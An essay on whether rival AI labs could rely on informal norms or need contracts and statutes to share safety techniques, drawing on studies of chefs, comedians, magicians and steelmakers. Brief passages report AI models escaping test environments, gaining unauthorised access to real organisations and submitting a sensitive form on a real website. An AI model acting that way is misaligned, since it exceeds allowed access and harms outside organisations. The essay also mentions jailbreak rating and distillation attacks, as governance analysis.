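# Informal norms and formal rules for sharing safety techniques among competing AI labs

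## What rival AI labs could share, and how norms differ from rules

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The few companies that do this compete for customers, researchers and investment. Each also works on safety, which means making its models behave as intended, testing them before release, and preventing people from misusing them. One lab's safety findings would often help the others. People who study AI governance disagree about whether unwritten custom is enough to get rivals to share these findings, or whether contracts and laws are needed.

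There is no official list of frontier developers. Six American companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026, and Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and France's Mistral. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, xAI now goes by SpaceXAI, so SpaceX in the accord and xAI in the index are the same developer.

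Amazon and Microsoft appear on neither list, but both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit through which some of the rivals already cooperate. The Forum's *Membership* page lists the other members as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An applicant must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, and commit to at least three years of financial support. Neither SpaceX nor any Chinese developer is a member.

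### What there is to share

A safety technique is a method for making a model behave as intended, or for testing, monitoring or safeguarding it. Suppose a lab finds that its model refuses dangerous requests in English but grants them in a less common language. It can generate thousands of artificial conversations in that language, each with a proper refusal, and train the model further on them. A rival would want to know how to generate the conversations, how many to use, and how to avoid making the model refuse harmless requests too. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) includes synthetic data of this sort among the permitted uses of what members learn from one another.

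Evaluation methods are safety techniques too, and a test is more useful when every lab uses the same one. Jailbreaks, for example, are reproducible tricks for getting a model to release information or abilities that its safeguards should block, and they vary in how much they could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common scale for rating jailbreaks that are relevant to hacking. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the trick, and how easily someone could discover it. Without such a scale, two labs may rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their effort on less dangerous ones. The framework is at version 1.0, and the Forum is still testing whether different assessors arrive at similar ratings.

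A vulnerability is a weakness in a model or its safeguards, and a threat is someone trying to get at the model or manipulate it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a threat. The company accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and train their own models on the answers. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's output is called distillation, and labs routinely do it with their own models. A rival that knew how those accounts behaved could look for the same pattern among its own customers. Anthropic called for coordinated action across the industry on national security grounds, since the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, because the accounts were copying its product.

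Incident information is an account of a harmful or unintended event, or a near miss, involving an AI system, and of its cause. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the access. Anthropic discovered the incidents three days after OpenAI's disclosure, a clear case of one lab's admission exposing another lab's problem.

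Public accounts leave things out, however. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder events, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company withheld some details and the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Labs could share more of that detail with each other through a confidential channel than in a blog post.

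Rival labs could do more than exchange knowledge. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, the legal scholar Felstead (2025) also lists shared computing power, jointly built models for safety testing, and agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. These joint projects raise harder problems, above all with competition law.

### Why a lab may say nothing

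Three bodies of law protect what a company invents or writes, and a lab can get all the protection they offer it without telling its rivals anything.

Trade secrecy comes closest to describing how labs hold their methods. In the United States, it covers information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It can also cover knowledge of what does not work, such as which training methods failed. The owner can sue someone who steals the secret or breaks a promise to keep it confidential, but not a rival who works out the same thing independently. Protection lasts only as long as the information stays secret. A lab therefore gives up this protection if it publishes a safety method, but can keep it if it shares the method with a rival under a confidentiality agreement.

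A patent, by contrast, gives the inventor an exclusive right, usually for twenty years from filing, but the inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. This duty to disclose applies only to those who seek a patent, and labs have reasons not to. American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas, which leaves the patentability of many mathematical and software methods in doubt, and a patent on a training method is hard to enforce when the infringement takes place inside a competitor's data centre.

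Copyright protects the wording of a research paper and the text of a computer program, published or not, but not the method the paper describes. Anyone may write their own code for a published safety technique and use it, unless a patent covers it. Copyright law does not require them to credit the method's inventors either, so a lab that publishes its best work has no legal guarantee of even being recognized for it.

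Any legal duty to disclose comes from a separate law. The European Union's AI Act, as Felstead notes, places evaluation and reporting duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Where no such law applies, a lab can choose whether to share, but competition and antitrust law both discourage it from sharing. A lab that spends time and money on safety while its rivals do not may fall behind. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors, and Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if the fear has little basis.

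### Norms, contracts and statutes

An informal norm is an unwritten rule that members of a group enforce on one another by gossiping about violators, refusing to deal with them or lowering their standing. A formal rule is a written obligation that a designated body can enforce. Formal rules include contracts, which the parties make for themselves, and statutes, which a legislature makes for everyone in its jurisdiction.

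| | Informal norm | Contract | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Nobody in particular; it grows out of the group's habits | The parties | A legislature |
| Who detects a breach | Colleagues and rivals | The other parties | A regulator, often with the help of compulsory reports or whistleblowers |
| Who punishes a breach | The group | A court or arbitrator, if an injured party brings a claim | A regulator or court, with fines or orders |
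| Whom it binds | Those who need the group's good opinion | Those who signed | Everyone the law covers, willing or not |

Suppose one lab warns another, in confidence, of a jailbreak that works on both their models, and the second lab's sales staff use the warning to disparage the first. If only a norm protected the warning, other labs would hear what happened and nobody would warn the second lab next time. If the labs had signed a confidentiality agreement, the first could sue. A statute would help only if a legislature had foreseen this kind of conduct and forbidden it.

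A chef who copies a colleague's signature dish has to put it on the menu, where others can see it. A lab that withholds a useful safety method leaves no evidence outside the lab, so its failure to share is much harder to detect, whether an informal norm or a formal rule forbids it.

Public pledges don't fit neatly into either column of the table. The White House accord is in writing and now includes dates, but Stan reports that the pledges remain voluntary, and a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. In practice, the accord works like a written norm. The Future of Life Institute publishes grades in the hope that embarrassment will deter bad conduct, somewhat as a fine would. In July 2026 its marks for information sharing ran from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers relied on public material and a company survey, so the marks are a better guide to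 openness towards the public than to what labs tell each other in private. The same index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if they neared certain danger thresholds. Those retreats show that a determined company can tolerate a bad grade, but not that pledges to share would go the same way, because pausing would set a lab back far more than sharing a test method would.

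### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI incidents often conflate. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, usually voluntary and dependent on trust. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a defined event has occurred, usually because a law or order requires it. Incident response means containing the event and recovering from it.

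| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, within a set period | As soon as someone identifies the incident |
| Direction | Many ways at once | One way, normally from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping the authorities aware of safety across the industry | Containing and repairing the damage |
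| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, as recipients | Internal teams and those affected |

Anthropic's conduct in July 2026 illustrates the difference between responding, sharing and reporting. Anthropic was responding when it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the first signs appeared, and then warned the affected organisations. It was sharing when it urged other labs to carry out similar reviews, though it did so in a public post rather than through a private channel. Reporting would have meant formally notifying a designated authority. The line between sharing and reporting is not always clear. In October, Anthropic briefed the White House on the milder cases. Under the Forum's definitions, such a briefing would be sharing if it was informal and voluntary, but reporting if it was formal notice of a qualifying incident, even if no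 law required it.

The distinction matters because each activity needs a different design. A reporting duty needs a precise threshold, or regulators will receive too many trivial notices and companies will interpret the rule as they please. Near misses and early warning signs fall below any sensible threshold, and the Forum would leave them to voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less in those channels if what they say there can trigger a duty to report. The Forum has a stake in this argument because a reporting law would bind its members.

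### Three positions

Some people think informal norms are enough to keep labs sharing safety techniques. They argue that researchers and labs depend enough on one another's good opinion for credit, gossip and exclusion to sustain sharing, much as they do among chefs. They also argue that involving lawyers would only slow sharing and make people guarded.

Others want binding rules. They argue that a lab under commercial pressure will withhold the knowledge that would hurt it most to reveal, even if its rivals disapprove. In their view, only a duty that an authority can enforce would bind a developer that does not care what the others think.

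The remaining position is that a members' agreement is better, such as the one the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. In a contract, a few labs can specify what they will share and what the recipients may do with it, which a norm leaves vague. They can also revise the contract faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

These camps disagree on three questions. The first is whether the conditions that make informal norms work in other trades hold among AI labs, given that some developers are outside the group and hoarding is hard to detect. The second is what a lab loses by sharing, either by giving up an advantage or by helping attackers. The third is whether legal duties to report weaken voluntary exchange, as the Forum fears, or whether the two can coexist.

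## The case for norms: chefs, comedians and magicians

A new recipe, joke or magic trick can make its inventor's career, and people keep inventing them even though the law does little to stop rivals from taking them. Legal scholars call trades like these the "negative spaces" of intellectual property. Several researchers have asked people in these trades how they manage, and found norms-based intellectual property, informal norms that give creators rights over their work much like those of patent, copyright or trade secrecy. These trades offer the strongest evidence for the hope that AI labs could share safety techniques without lawyers.

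### What chefs will tell each other

Fauchart and von Hippel (2008), in *Norms-Based Intellectual Property Systems*, studied accomplished chefs in France. They chose haute cuisine because its recipes are valuable and the law barely protects them. A recipe is rarely novel enough for a patent, and copyright covers a cookbook's prose and photographs but not the ingredients and steps. Trade secrecy could cover what diners don't see in the kitchen, but none of the chefs interviewed could recall anyone going to court over a trade secret. A good deal of money is still at stake, because Michelin's inspectors reward new dishes and a restaurant that loses a star can lose as much as half its sales.

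They began by interviewing ten chefs, seven of whom had Michelin stars. All ten described the same unwritten rules. A chef must not copy a colleague's recipe exactly, though a creative variation is fine. A chef who learns a secret from a colleague must not pass it on without permission. And a chef who presents someone else's recipe must name its author. The chefs couldn't say exactly how different a variation has to be, but they thought they could recognize a copy.

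Each rule works roughly like a legal protection. The ban on copying gives the inventor of a dish something like a patent, since colleagues don't copy the dish even when they could work it out from public information. The confidentiality norm replaces a non-disclosure agreement, and nobody has to draft a contract or even mention confidentiality. One chef remarked, "I do not have to say this." The credit norm resembles authors' right, in some countries, to have their names on their work. Chefs punish violations with gossip, a loss of standing and silence the next time the violator asks for help. One famous chef wrote an angry letter to a former employee who had cooked his recipes on television without naming him, and sent copies to his colleagues.

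The ten interviews could show what chefs profess but not whether they act on it, so Fauchart and von Hippel posted a questionnaire to 485 chefs recognised by the Michelin guide. They got 104 back, of which 94 were usable. Most of these came from chefs with one star, and none from a chef with three. Requests for help were common. In the past year, 90% of the chefs had received at least one from a colleague, and 28% had received six or more.

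In the main test, each chef described the last time he had given a colleague information about a recipe and the last time he had refused, and answered the same questions about both colleagues. If chefs enforce the norms, they should expect worse behaviour from the colleague they refused, and they did. The difference was clear for exact copying (p = 0.0035, from 61 chefs) and for giving credit (p = 0.014, from 72), but weaker for passing on secrets (p = 0.063, from 65). A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were none, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. These tests were also one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction, which makes them easier to pass. The evidence for the confidentiality norm therefore falls short of the usual standard, and that is the norm labs would most need in order to warn each other about jailbreaks.

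These results could also arise if chefs who have refused a colleague decide afterwards that the colleague deserved it. Fauchart and von Hippel raise this possibility and tried to reduce it by not mentioning norms in their covering letter and by scattering neutrally worded questions about copying and credit among the others. They also concede that a chef may refuse a likely copier to protect his own recipe, not to punish anyone, but they argue that this makes no difference because the likely copier is refused either way.

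That seems premature. They cite game theory work by Bendor and Swistak, which found that a norm remains stable only if bystanders punish both violators and other bystanders who decline to join in. A chef who guards his own recipes does neither. The interviews describe bystanders joining in, but the questionnaire can't distinguish them from chefs protecting their own interests.

The survey is more convincing on why chefs share at all. It measured how chefs thought helping or refusing a colleague would affect that colleague's willingness to help in future.

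| | Less willing | No change | More willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef gave the information | 4 | 42 | 22 |
| Chef refused | 23 | 43 | 2 |

Chefs mostly ticked "no change" when the two chefs had already been sharing equally, so one more favour made no difference. Otherwise, they expected both help and refusal to be returned in kind. Fauchart and von Hippel conclude that the chefs were trading information rather than giving it away.

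Chefs do give some information away, often their best. Of the information they would reveal to everybody at once, in a cookbook or on television, 78% was of high value, meaning it concerned a dish that was essential to the menu and unlike anything their direct competitors offered. Of what they would tell privately to anyone who asked, only 26% was of high value. The credit norm helps explain the difference. A chef who helps a stranger privately gains no fame and very often gets no favour in return. A published recipe carries its author's name, and 80% of the chefs agreed that publishing attracts customers and builds a reputation.

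Chefs are still careful about what they publish. They often keep a new dish to themselves for a while before publishing it, and one interviewee said the printed version may leave out a technique or even an ingredient.

### The Italian experiment

Di Stefano, King and Verona asked chefs in Italy similar questions and reported the answers in *Kitchen confidential?* (2013). According to Tuck School of Business' *How Italian Chefs Share Knowledge*, they first consulted eight Michelin chefs in Milan, who all described the same three rules as the French chefs. The researchers then wrote realistic scenarios in which one chef passes knowledge to another, sent them to the head chefs of 2,529 restaurants, and received 492 complete replies.

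Asking chefs about imagined requests is a better design than asking people to remember two old conversations, because researchers can change one detail, such as the reputation of the person asking, and see whether the answers change. The weakness is that researchers learn what chefs intend to do, which may differ from what chefs do when they are busy.

The chefs were less willing to share information with a competitor. They were more willing to share with a chef of high repute, who has less need to steal and more to offer in return, and when they could easily see what the other chef did with the information, as they can with a restaurant down the street. In a follow-up, *Too Many Cooks Spoil the Broth?*, Di Stefano, King and Verona (2016) found that chefs expect nearby colleagues to keep to the norms, which helps explain why neighbours share more.

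The 2013 study supports the case for norms, but its abstract concludes that they are "not complete substitutes" for other ways of protecting knowledge. Italian chefs relied on trust when they thought it would hold, and otherwise kept their knowledge to themselves. Bocconi University's *Revealing Secret Recipes* contrasts a very innovative chef, who loses a great deal if someone copies a single recipe, with two chefs who both gain from exchanging what they know because they want to promote a shared culinary philosophy. Personal ties also seem to matter. *Knowledge Transfer in Haute Cuisine*, which draws on interviews with almost every Michelin-starred chef in Catalonia, lists admiration and recognition among the things that encourage exchange.

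### Punishing a copier

In March 2006 an Australian chef working in New York looked at the website of Interlude, a restaurant in Melbourne, and thought he recognised the food. On eGullet, an online forum for chefs and serious diners, he posted links to Interlude's photographs and to those of well-known American restaurants. The dishes looked identical, down to the arrangement on the plate.

Interlude's owner and chef, Robin Wickens, took the photographs down and replied the next day. He said that he had been an intern at the famous Chicago restaurant Alinea, that the techniques he saw there had given him ideas, and that people were bound to imitate such work and "evolve it". Most of the forum was unimpressed. One member suggested that he was failing to evolve it, and another warned that New York was watching. The site's managers closed the discussion after five days, and newspapers soon picked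 up the story. Wickens wrote to Grant Achatz of Alinea and Wylie Dufresne of WD-50 in New York to apologise for not crediting them.

A court could not have acted so fast, and it would have had little legal basis to act. Alinea's co-owner agreed that there was no intellectual property case and spoke instead of "intellectual integrity". Fauchart and von Hippel tell the story to show how quickly and cheaply norms can be enforced. The story also shows the limits of norms, since the American chefs got an apology but no money.

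However, conditions for enforcement were nearly ideal. Anyone could check the evidence by comparing photographs. The accused was a rising young chef who had copied more eminent ones and plainly cared what they thought of him. In *Sanctioning in the Wild*, Di Stefano, King and Verona (2015) studied the harder case of how chefs treat a more powerful violator. They interviewed 23 chefs and then ran another scenario experiment. Todesco's *Crime and Punishment in Gourmet Cuisine Kitchens* reports 534 completed surveys. That is 21.1% of 2,529, the same response rate that the business school reported for the earlier study, so both experiments probably drew on the same mailing and should not count as independent confirmation.

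Italian chefs commonly punish someone who violates a norm by no longer sharing knowledge with him, no longer lending him ingredients or staff, or gossiping about him. But they don't punish automatically. Their propensity to punish fell by 17.2% when the violator had a high reputation and rose by 18.4% when he worked nearby. Todesco explains that the main risk of punishing someone is that other chefs may see the punishment itself as bad behaviour, although in theory they should support the punisher.

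Anger sometimes overrode the calculation. Chefs reacted most instinctively when a colleague misused a recipe, especially one for a signature dish, and less so over a cooking technique, which most customers and critics never see. A safety technique is more like a cooking technique than a recipe, because few of an AI model's users could tell whose training method had made it behave safely.

Norms need people who are willing to punish violations, but the study also found that chefs with an above-median propensity to punish were 18.2% less inclined to share knowledge in the first place. They seem to have expected that they would feel obliged to punish a betrayal and would find it unpleasant, so they avoided the exchange.

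### Who owns a joke

Copyright protects comedians' jokes in principle, yet Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, could not find a single copyright suit between rival comedians. Few comedians can afford a lawsuit. A thief can escape copyright by rewriting the joke, and a comedian who sues must show that the other person did not think of it independently.

Oliar and Sprigman interviewed nineteen working comedians by telephone. They picked half at random from a list kept by Comedy Central and found the rest through a MySpace group and personal contacts. They call the research exploratory and don't claim the sample is representative, but the comedians' accounts were consistent with each other and with what others in the trade had written.

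The norms they described are stricter than the law. A comedian may not take another's joke or even its premise, unless the premise is commonplace, and the ban never expires. Naming the originator on stage is at best a partial excuse, and many comedians don't accept it. If one comedian thinks of a premise and a friend supplies the punchline, copyright would make them joint owners, but comedians consider the punchline a gift and the joke the first comedian's property. When two comedians arrive at the same joke separately, it generally belongs to whoever first performs it on television. Comedians also sell jokes, usually by spoken agreement, and the seller can't perform the joke again or even tell people that he wrote it.

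These rules are crude because other comedians enforce them and need to be able to recognise a theft when they hear one. If two people could own the same joke, or one could license it to another, a comic who heard two people tell it would not know whether one had stolen it.

A comedy bill may have eight or ten performers on it, and they watch one another. A comedian who thinks someone has taken his material usually talks to that person privately first, explaining how long he has been telling the joke and who has heard it. Often one of them drops the joke. If they believe they each invented it independently, they may agree to tell it in different parts of the country, or not on the same night. When talking fails, the aggrieved comedian tells other people what happened and refuses to share a bill with the offender. Booking agents, many of whom used to be comedians, may stop taking the offender's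 calls.

One interviewee learned that another comic had performed ten minutes of his act, word for word, at a club in Akron. He went on stage there, told the audience about the copying, and performed the same ten minutes himself. The club fired the other comic. A few disputes have ended in physical fights, though none of the nineteen interviewees had seen this happen.

As with the Italian chefs, fame offers joke thieves some protection. Interviewees said that enforcement usually fails when the thief is more popular than the victim, because a club owner may care more about filling the club than about the theft. They thought most of the audience doesn't care who wrote the jokes.

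Even so, the system works surprisingly well. Scholars had expected such norms mainly in small, close-knit groups whose members meet repeatedly, but the United States had about 3,000 working comedians spread across the country, many of whom would never meet. Oliar and Sprigman think the norms held anyway because the law offered no useful alternative, comedians could monitor one another's acts, and news of copying spread easily. There are far fewer frontier labs than comedians, so numbers alone are no obstacle to norms among them.

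### From free copying to ownership

Comedians did not always have these norms. In vaudeville, the variety theatre of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, they took one another's material freely. George Burns recalled a theatre manager in North Dakota who posted a list of about a hundred jokes that performers were not to use because the audience had already heard them. Burns said the performers all obeyed but copied the jokes down to use in the next town. As late as the 1940s, Milton Berle joked on the radio about stealing other comedians' material.

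The norm against joke theft grew stronger from the 1960s. Oliar and Sprigman argue that television made ownership more worth defending. A vaudeville comedian whose joke someone had stolen could take it to another part of the country, but a thief who told it on television could use it up for the whole nation. They argue that theft also became easier to catch, because national comedy clubs put several comedians on one bill in the 1970s and 1980s. By then, comedians such as Mort Sahl and Lenny Bruce had also moved the trade from interchangeable one-liners to personal monologues, which are much easier to recognise when someone else tells them.

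A trade without a norm may acquire one when circumstances change, as comedy did, so the absence of a strong sharing norm among AI labs today would not prove that none can develop. Norms also seem to affect what people invent. When anyone could copy a joke, comedians worked on timing and delivery, which were hard to steal. After the norm against copying took hold, they put more effort into original writing. Oliar and Sprigman do not claim that the norm caused this shift, since censorship was also receding and the culture was changing. They think the norm and the shift reinforced each other.

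### Magicians and their secrets

Of these trades, magicians are the closest to an AI lab in that what they own is largely method. In *Secrets Revealed*, Jacob Loshin, then a law student at Yale, argued that magicians' own norms protect their methods effectively where the law doesn't. *IP Policy Is Tricky* (2007), a review of his paper on the law blog The Laboratorium, sets out the argument in three parts. Magicians distract the public with cheap gimmicks from the magic shop, which they don't mind people understanding. They forbid one another to tell outsiders how the valuable tricks work. Among themselves, they credit the originator of a trick and allow him a moderate right to keep it to himself.

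The norms allow sharing within the trade, and magicians have good reasons to share. Young performers need to learn existing tricks from established ones. Many magicians also earn part of their living by selling their tricks, according to a story in The World (2013) about outside sellers who copy tricks and ignore the norms. Some of the rules are written down. *The Effects of Exposure on the Ecology of the Magic Industry* (Sherlock, 2015) describes ethical codes in which magicians' professional organisations urge their members not to reveal methods.

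Magicians who steal a trick or fail to give credit can expect their colleagues to shame and shun them, according to Boing Boing (2007). *Intellectual Property Among Magicians* (Salmon, 2007) quotes an example from Loshin's paper. The magician Walter Zaney Blaney complained to an English company that was selling a copy of his illusion, and its owner told him that no court in the world could stop it. Instead of suing, Blaney told his friends in the Magic Circle, the London magicians' society, and by his account the company was soon bankrupt. Blaney is describing his own success, and his story doesn't establish that gossip alone ruined the company. But it shows how a boycott could work against a firm whose customers were all magicians.

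Observers disagree about how well the law could have protected magic tricks. Loshin, in the Laboratorium's summary, finds all three kinds of legal protection a poor fit because a patent requires the magician to publish the secret, copyright covers only the patter, and trade secrecy is little use for something performed before thousands of people. Princeton CITP's *Intellectual Property and Magicians* argues that many tricks could qualify for patents or as trade secrets, but that magicians rarely seek this protection. If that is right, magic is better evidence for norms than cooking is, because magicians had a legal alternative and mostly didn't use it.

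The reviewer at The Laboratorium is sceptical for other reasons. The American duo Penn and Teller have performed the cups-and-balls trick with transparent cups, so that the audience sees everything, and they remain in good standing with other magicians. Loshin could reply that the trick was already common property, but the reviewer suspects that any such case could be explained away by deciding that the secret wasn't valuable. He also doubts that magic can teach other trades much, because part of a trick's value depends on the audience not knowing how it works, which isn't true of most inventions. A reader's comment under the review adds a small piece of evidence against the norms. The British magician Paul Daniels reportedly paid about £10,000 for a trick and then never performed it on television or in stage shows, because he expected other magicians to copy it.

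### Which of these norms suit AI safety

The credit norm transfers most easily. It would give inventors recognition that copyright law does not, and it would take only a line in a technical report. It might also encourage labs to publish their best methods. French chefs publish valuable recipes because their names go with them, and a lab that wants a reputation for safety has a similar reason to publish. The comedians' television rule suggests that labs could settle who came first by crediting the earliest dated public account, which would reward prompt publication. Joint work, which the comedians' norms handle badly, would not be a problem because a report can credit five labs as easily as one.

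However, like a chef who leaves an ingredient out of a cookbook recipe, a lab could publish a paper and collect the credit while leaving out the mixture of training data that makes the method work. Labs could guard against this by giving full credit only for methods that somebody else has reproduced.

Norms of confidentiality also carry over to AI labs. Details of a jailbreak or an incident are useful to a rival's safety team but may be dangerous or embarrassing if made public. The chefs' rule, that the recipient of a secret needs permission to pass it on, suits such cases fairly well. If one lab warns another about a jailbreak, and the second lab finds that it also works on a third company's model, the second lab can ask the first for permission to pass on the warning. But if attackers are already using the jailbreak, waiting for an answer could do harm. The labs would do better to agree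 beforehand on who else may be told, though such an agreement is already close to a contract.

Magicians' norms allow insiders, but not the public, to know how a trick works. This would be a poor model for AI labs. Audiences lose nothing by not knowing and may enjoy the trick more, but people who rely on an AI system are worse off if labs discuss its failures only among themselves.

The ban on copying suits safety techniques badly, because it exists to keep a dish or a joke scarce, while a safety technique does the most good when every lab uses it. If a lab trained its model to refuse dangerous requests in a less common language, the chefs' rule would require a rival to vary the method, perhaps by generating different conversations or using fewer of them. The rival would then have to test the variation, which might not work. The rule would be even worse for evaluations, since labs need to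 run the same test.

Labs can look to science for a better rule on copying. Fauchart and von Hippel suspect that scientists, unlike chefs, have no ban on exact copying, because they value the replication of experiments as long as whoever replicates one gives credit. They note that the chefs' norms on credit and confidentiality do resemble ones other researchers have reported among scientists. Labs could keep those two norms and replace the ban with a norm of copying freely and giving credit.

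But the ban on copying is part of a chef's reward for inventing a dish, since customers have to come to his restaurant for it. Without the ban, his only rewards would be credit and return favours. Vaudeville comedians, whose jokes anyone could take, put their effort into delivery. A lab whose rivals immediately adopted its safety methods might likewise put more effort into things they couldn't adopt.

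Labs should need little incentive to share some kinds of safety work. Fauchart and von Hippel use the telephone to show that an inventor can gain from being copied even when nobody knows his name. Someone who tells the world how to build a telephone ends up with more people to call. A shared scale for rating jailbreaks works the same way, because every lab that adopts it makes the other labs' ratings more useful.

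A larger difficulty is that none of these trades requires its members to share. *Kitchen confidential?* distinguishes norms of disclosure, which require people to reveal what they know, from norms of use, which govern what the recipient may do with it. The chefs' three rules are all norms of use, so a chef who tells his colleagues nothing breaks none of them. The comedians' rules don't require sharing either. Norms of use can encourage sharing indirectly by making it safer for people already inclined to share, but they give nobody grounds to shame a lab that keeps its safety research to itself.

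For that, labs would need a norm of disclosure, as scientists have. The sociologist Robert Merton described a norm among scientists of openly sharing their results and methods. Fauchart and von Hippel note that later researchers found that this norm has limits when scientists or their employers claim the work as property. Safety researchers at frontier labs work for employers that make such claims.

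Labs would also have to rethink punishment. Chefs punish a violator mainly by telling him nothing more, so he misses out on some recipes. If labs stopped sharing information with a rival that had misused a confidential warning, the rival would keep running a model with weaknesses the others knew about, and much of the harm would fall on its users or on the targets of anyone who exploited those weaknesses. Labs would do better to gossip about the offender and withhold credit from it, because they could still send it urgent warnings.

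## The case for norms: rivals who pass on their methods

Some engineers and physicians expect colleagues who have solved a problem to explain how, and colleagues who take help to be ready to give it. Norms like these are closer to what AI safety needs than the norms chefs and comedians use to stop colleagues from copying them.

### Steelmakers who answered the phone

In the 1980s about forty American companies ran steel minimills, plants that melt scrap in an electric furnace instead of making steel from ore. Many sold the same products as their neighbours, so a company that found a cheaper way to run a furnace had reason to keep it secret. Eric von Hippel, one of the two researchers who studied the French chefs, interviewed managers at eleven of these companies. He reported in *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988) that ten of them routinely shared their methods with other firms, and some shared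 them with direct competitors. Sometimes a firm trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent its own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

An engineer with a problem would typically ring somebody he had met at a conference. The other engineer refused if the answer was vital to his own firm, but helped if it was merely useful and the caller seemed likely to know something worth having one day. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but the caller felt he owed one. Von Hippel calls this know-how trading, the informal exchange of proprietary technical information between rivals who expect favours in return.

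The firms could keep some methods secret, so an inability to do so doesn't fully explain their sharing. They couldn't hide equipment that any visitor would see on a plant tour, but one generally open firm kept a minor rolling method to itself for several years. It earned an extra $140 a ton on a shape nobody else could make, at a time when an ordinary ton of wire rod cost about $284 to produce. Then its production staff explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, and the sales department was furious. Engineers who decide for themselves what to trade will sometimes give away too much.

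Quanex, the one firm that refused to trade, said that it had nothing to learn from the others and that it really belonged among the makers of specialty steel, who it said kept their secrets. Some of the other firms disputed the first claim, and a later survey casts doubt on whether specialty steel makers were so secretive. *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms* (Schrader 1990) reports 294 usable replies to a questionnaire sent to 477 technical managers at minimill and specialty steel companies. Of those who replied, 83% had given technical information to someone at another steel company in the previous year. Schrader does not separate the two kinds of company, but with a share that high, secrecy can hardly have been the rule among specialty steel makers.

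Schrader asked half of the managers about the last request they had granted and the other half about the last one they had refused. This improves on the chefs' survey, in which the same person described both and could make the colleague he had refused sound worse. Forty-three of the managers asked about a refusal said they hadn't refused anyone.

Managers were more likely to help if they expected the other person to share more in return, and if that person knew a lot. They were less likely to help a direct competitor, or to share information that was important to their own firm, unless the other person could easily have learned it elsewhere. Even so, 29.4% of the information went to likely competitors. Friendship made no significant difference to whether managers helped, though it may well have influenced whom people called.

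Know-how for meeting environmental and safety regulations belonged, with maintenance know-how, to a group on which steel firms barely competed. Managers seemed readier to share know-how in this group, but the effect was statistically significant only after Schrader filled in missing answers with estimates. The effect may also not carry over to AI, because some AI labs advertise the safety of their models, whereas steel buyers did not choose suppliers for their furnace safety.

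The steelmakers also had a neater rule about secrets than the chefs. According to managers Schrader interviewed beforehand, a firm that received know-how from another shouldn't pass it to a third, but could say that it existed and who had it. A lab that learned of a jailbreak from a rival could likewise refer a third lab to that rival without revealing how the jailbreak works.

News of uncooperative behaviour travelled fast in the steel industry, so a manager who let down one contact risked losing several. Firms that took part in the trading also seemed to do better. Their managers rated their firms' economic success at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.7 at firms that stayed out. This doesn't show that trading made them successful, because a successful firm has more to offer and gets more calls. Managers outside the US had the same habit. *Informal Cooperation in the US and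 Germany* (Sattler and Schrader, 1998) later compared 438 managers in the two countries and found that the Germans talked to colleagues at other companies more often than the Americans did.

Firms traded know-how less freely when more was at stake. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they normally exchanged most know-how freely. When a competition for a big government contract approached, they stopped telling rivals anything that might affect who won, and they resumed after the award. Oil and chemical companies often preferred formal licences because their know-how was worth so much. Von Hippel concludes that informal trading works best for know-how that already exists, is protected only by secrecy, and is worth too little to justify negotiating a contract. Much safety work at AI labs consists of small improvements that fit this description, but a method that made a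 model markedly more reliable would be too valuable to fit it.

Managers may also object to informal trades. In *"Managed" informal information trading* (1996), a study of oil exploration firms, von Hippel and Schrader note that many managers fear losses from trading that nobody supervises or records. An AI lab has more reason to worry than a steel mill, because a careless conversation about a jailbreak could help an attacker.

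### Publishing for everyone

Steelmakers told people who could tell them something back. Some nineteenth-century industries went further and published what they knew for anyone to use.

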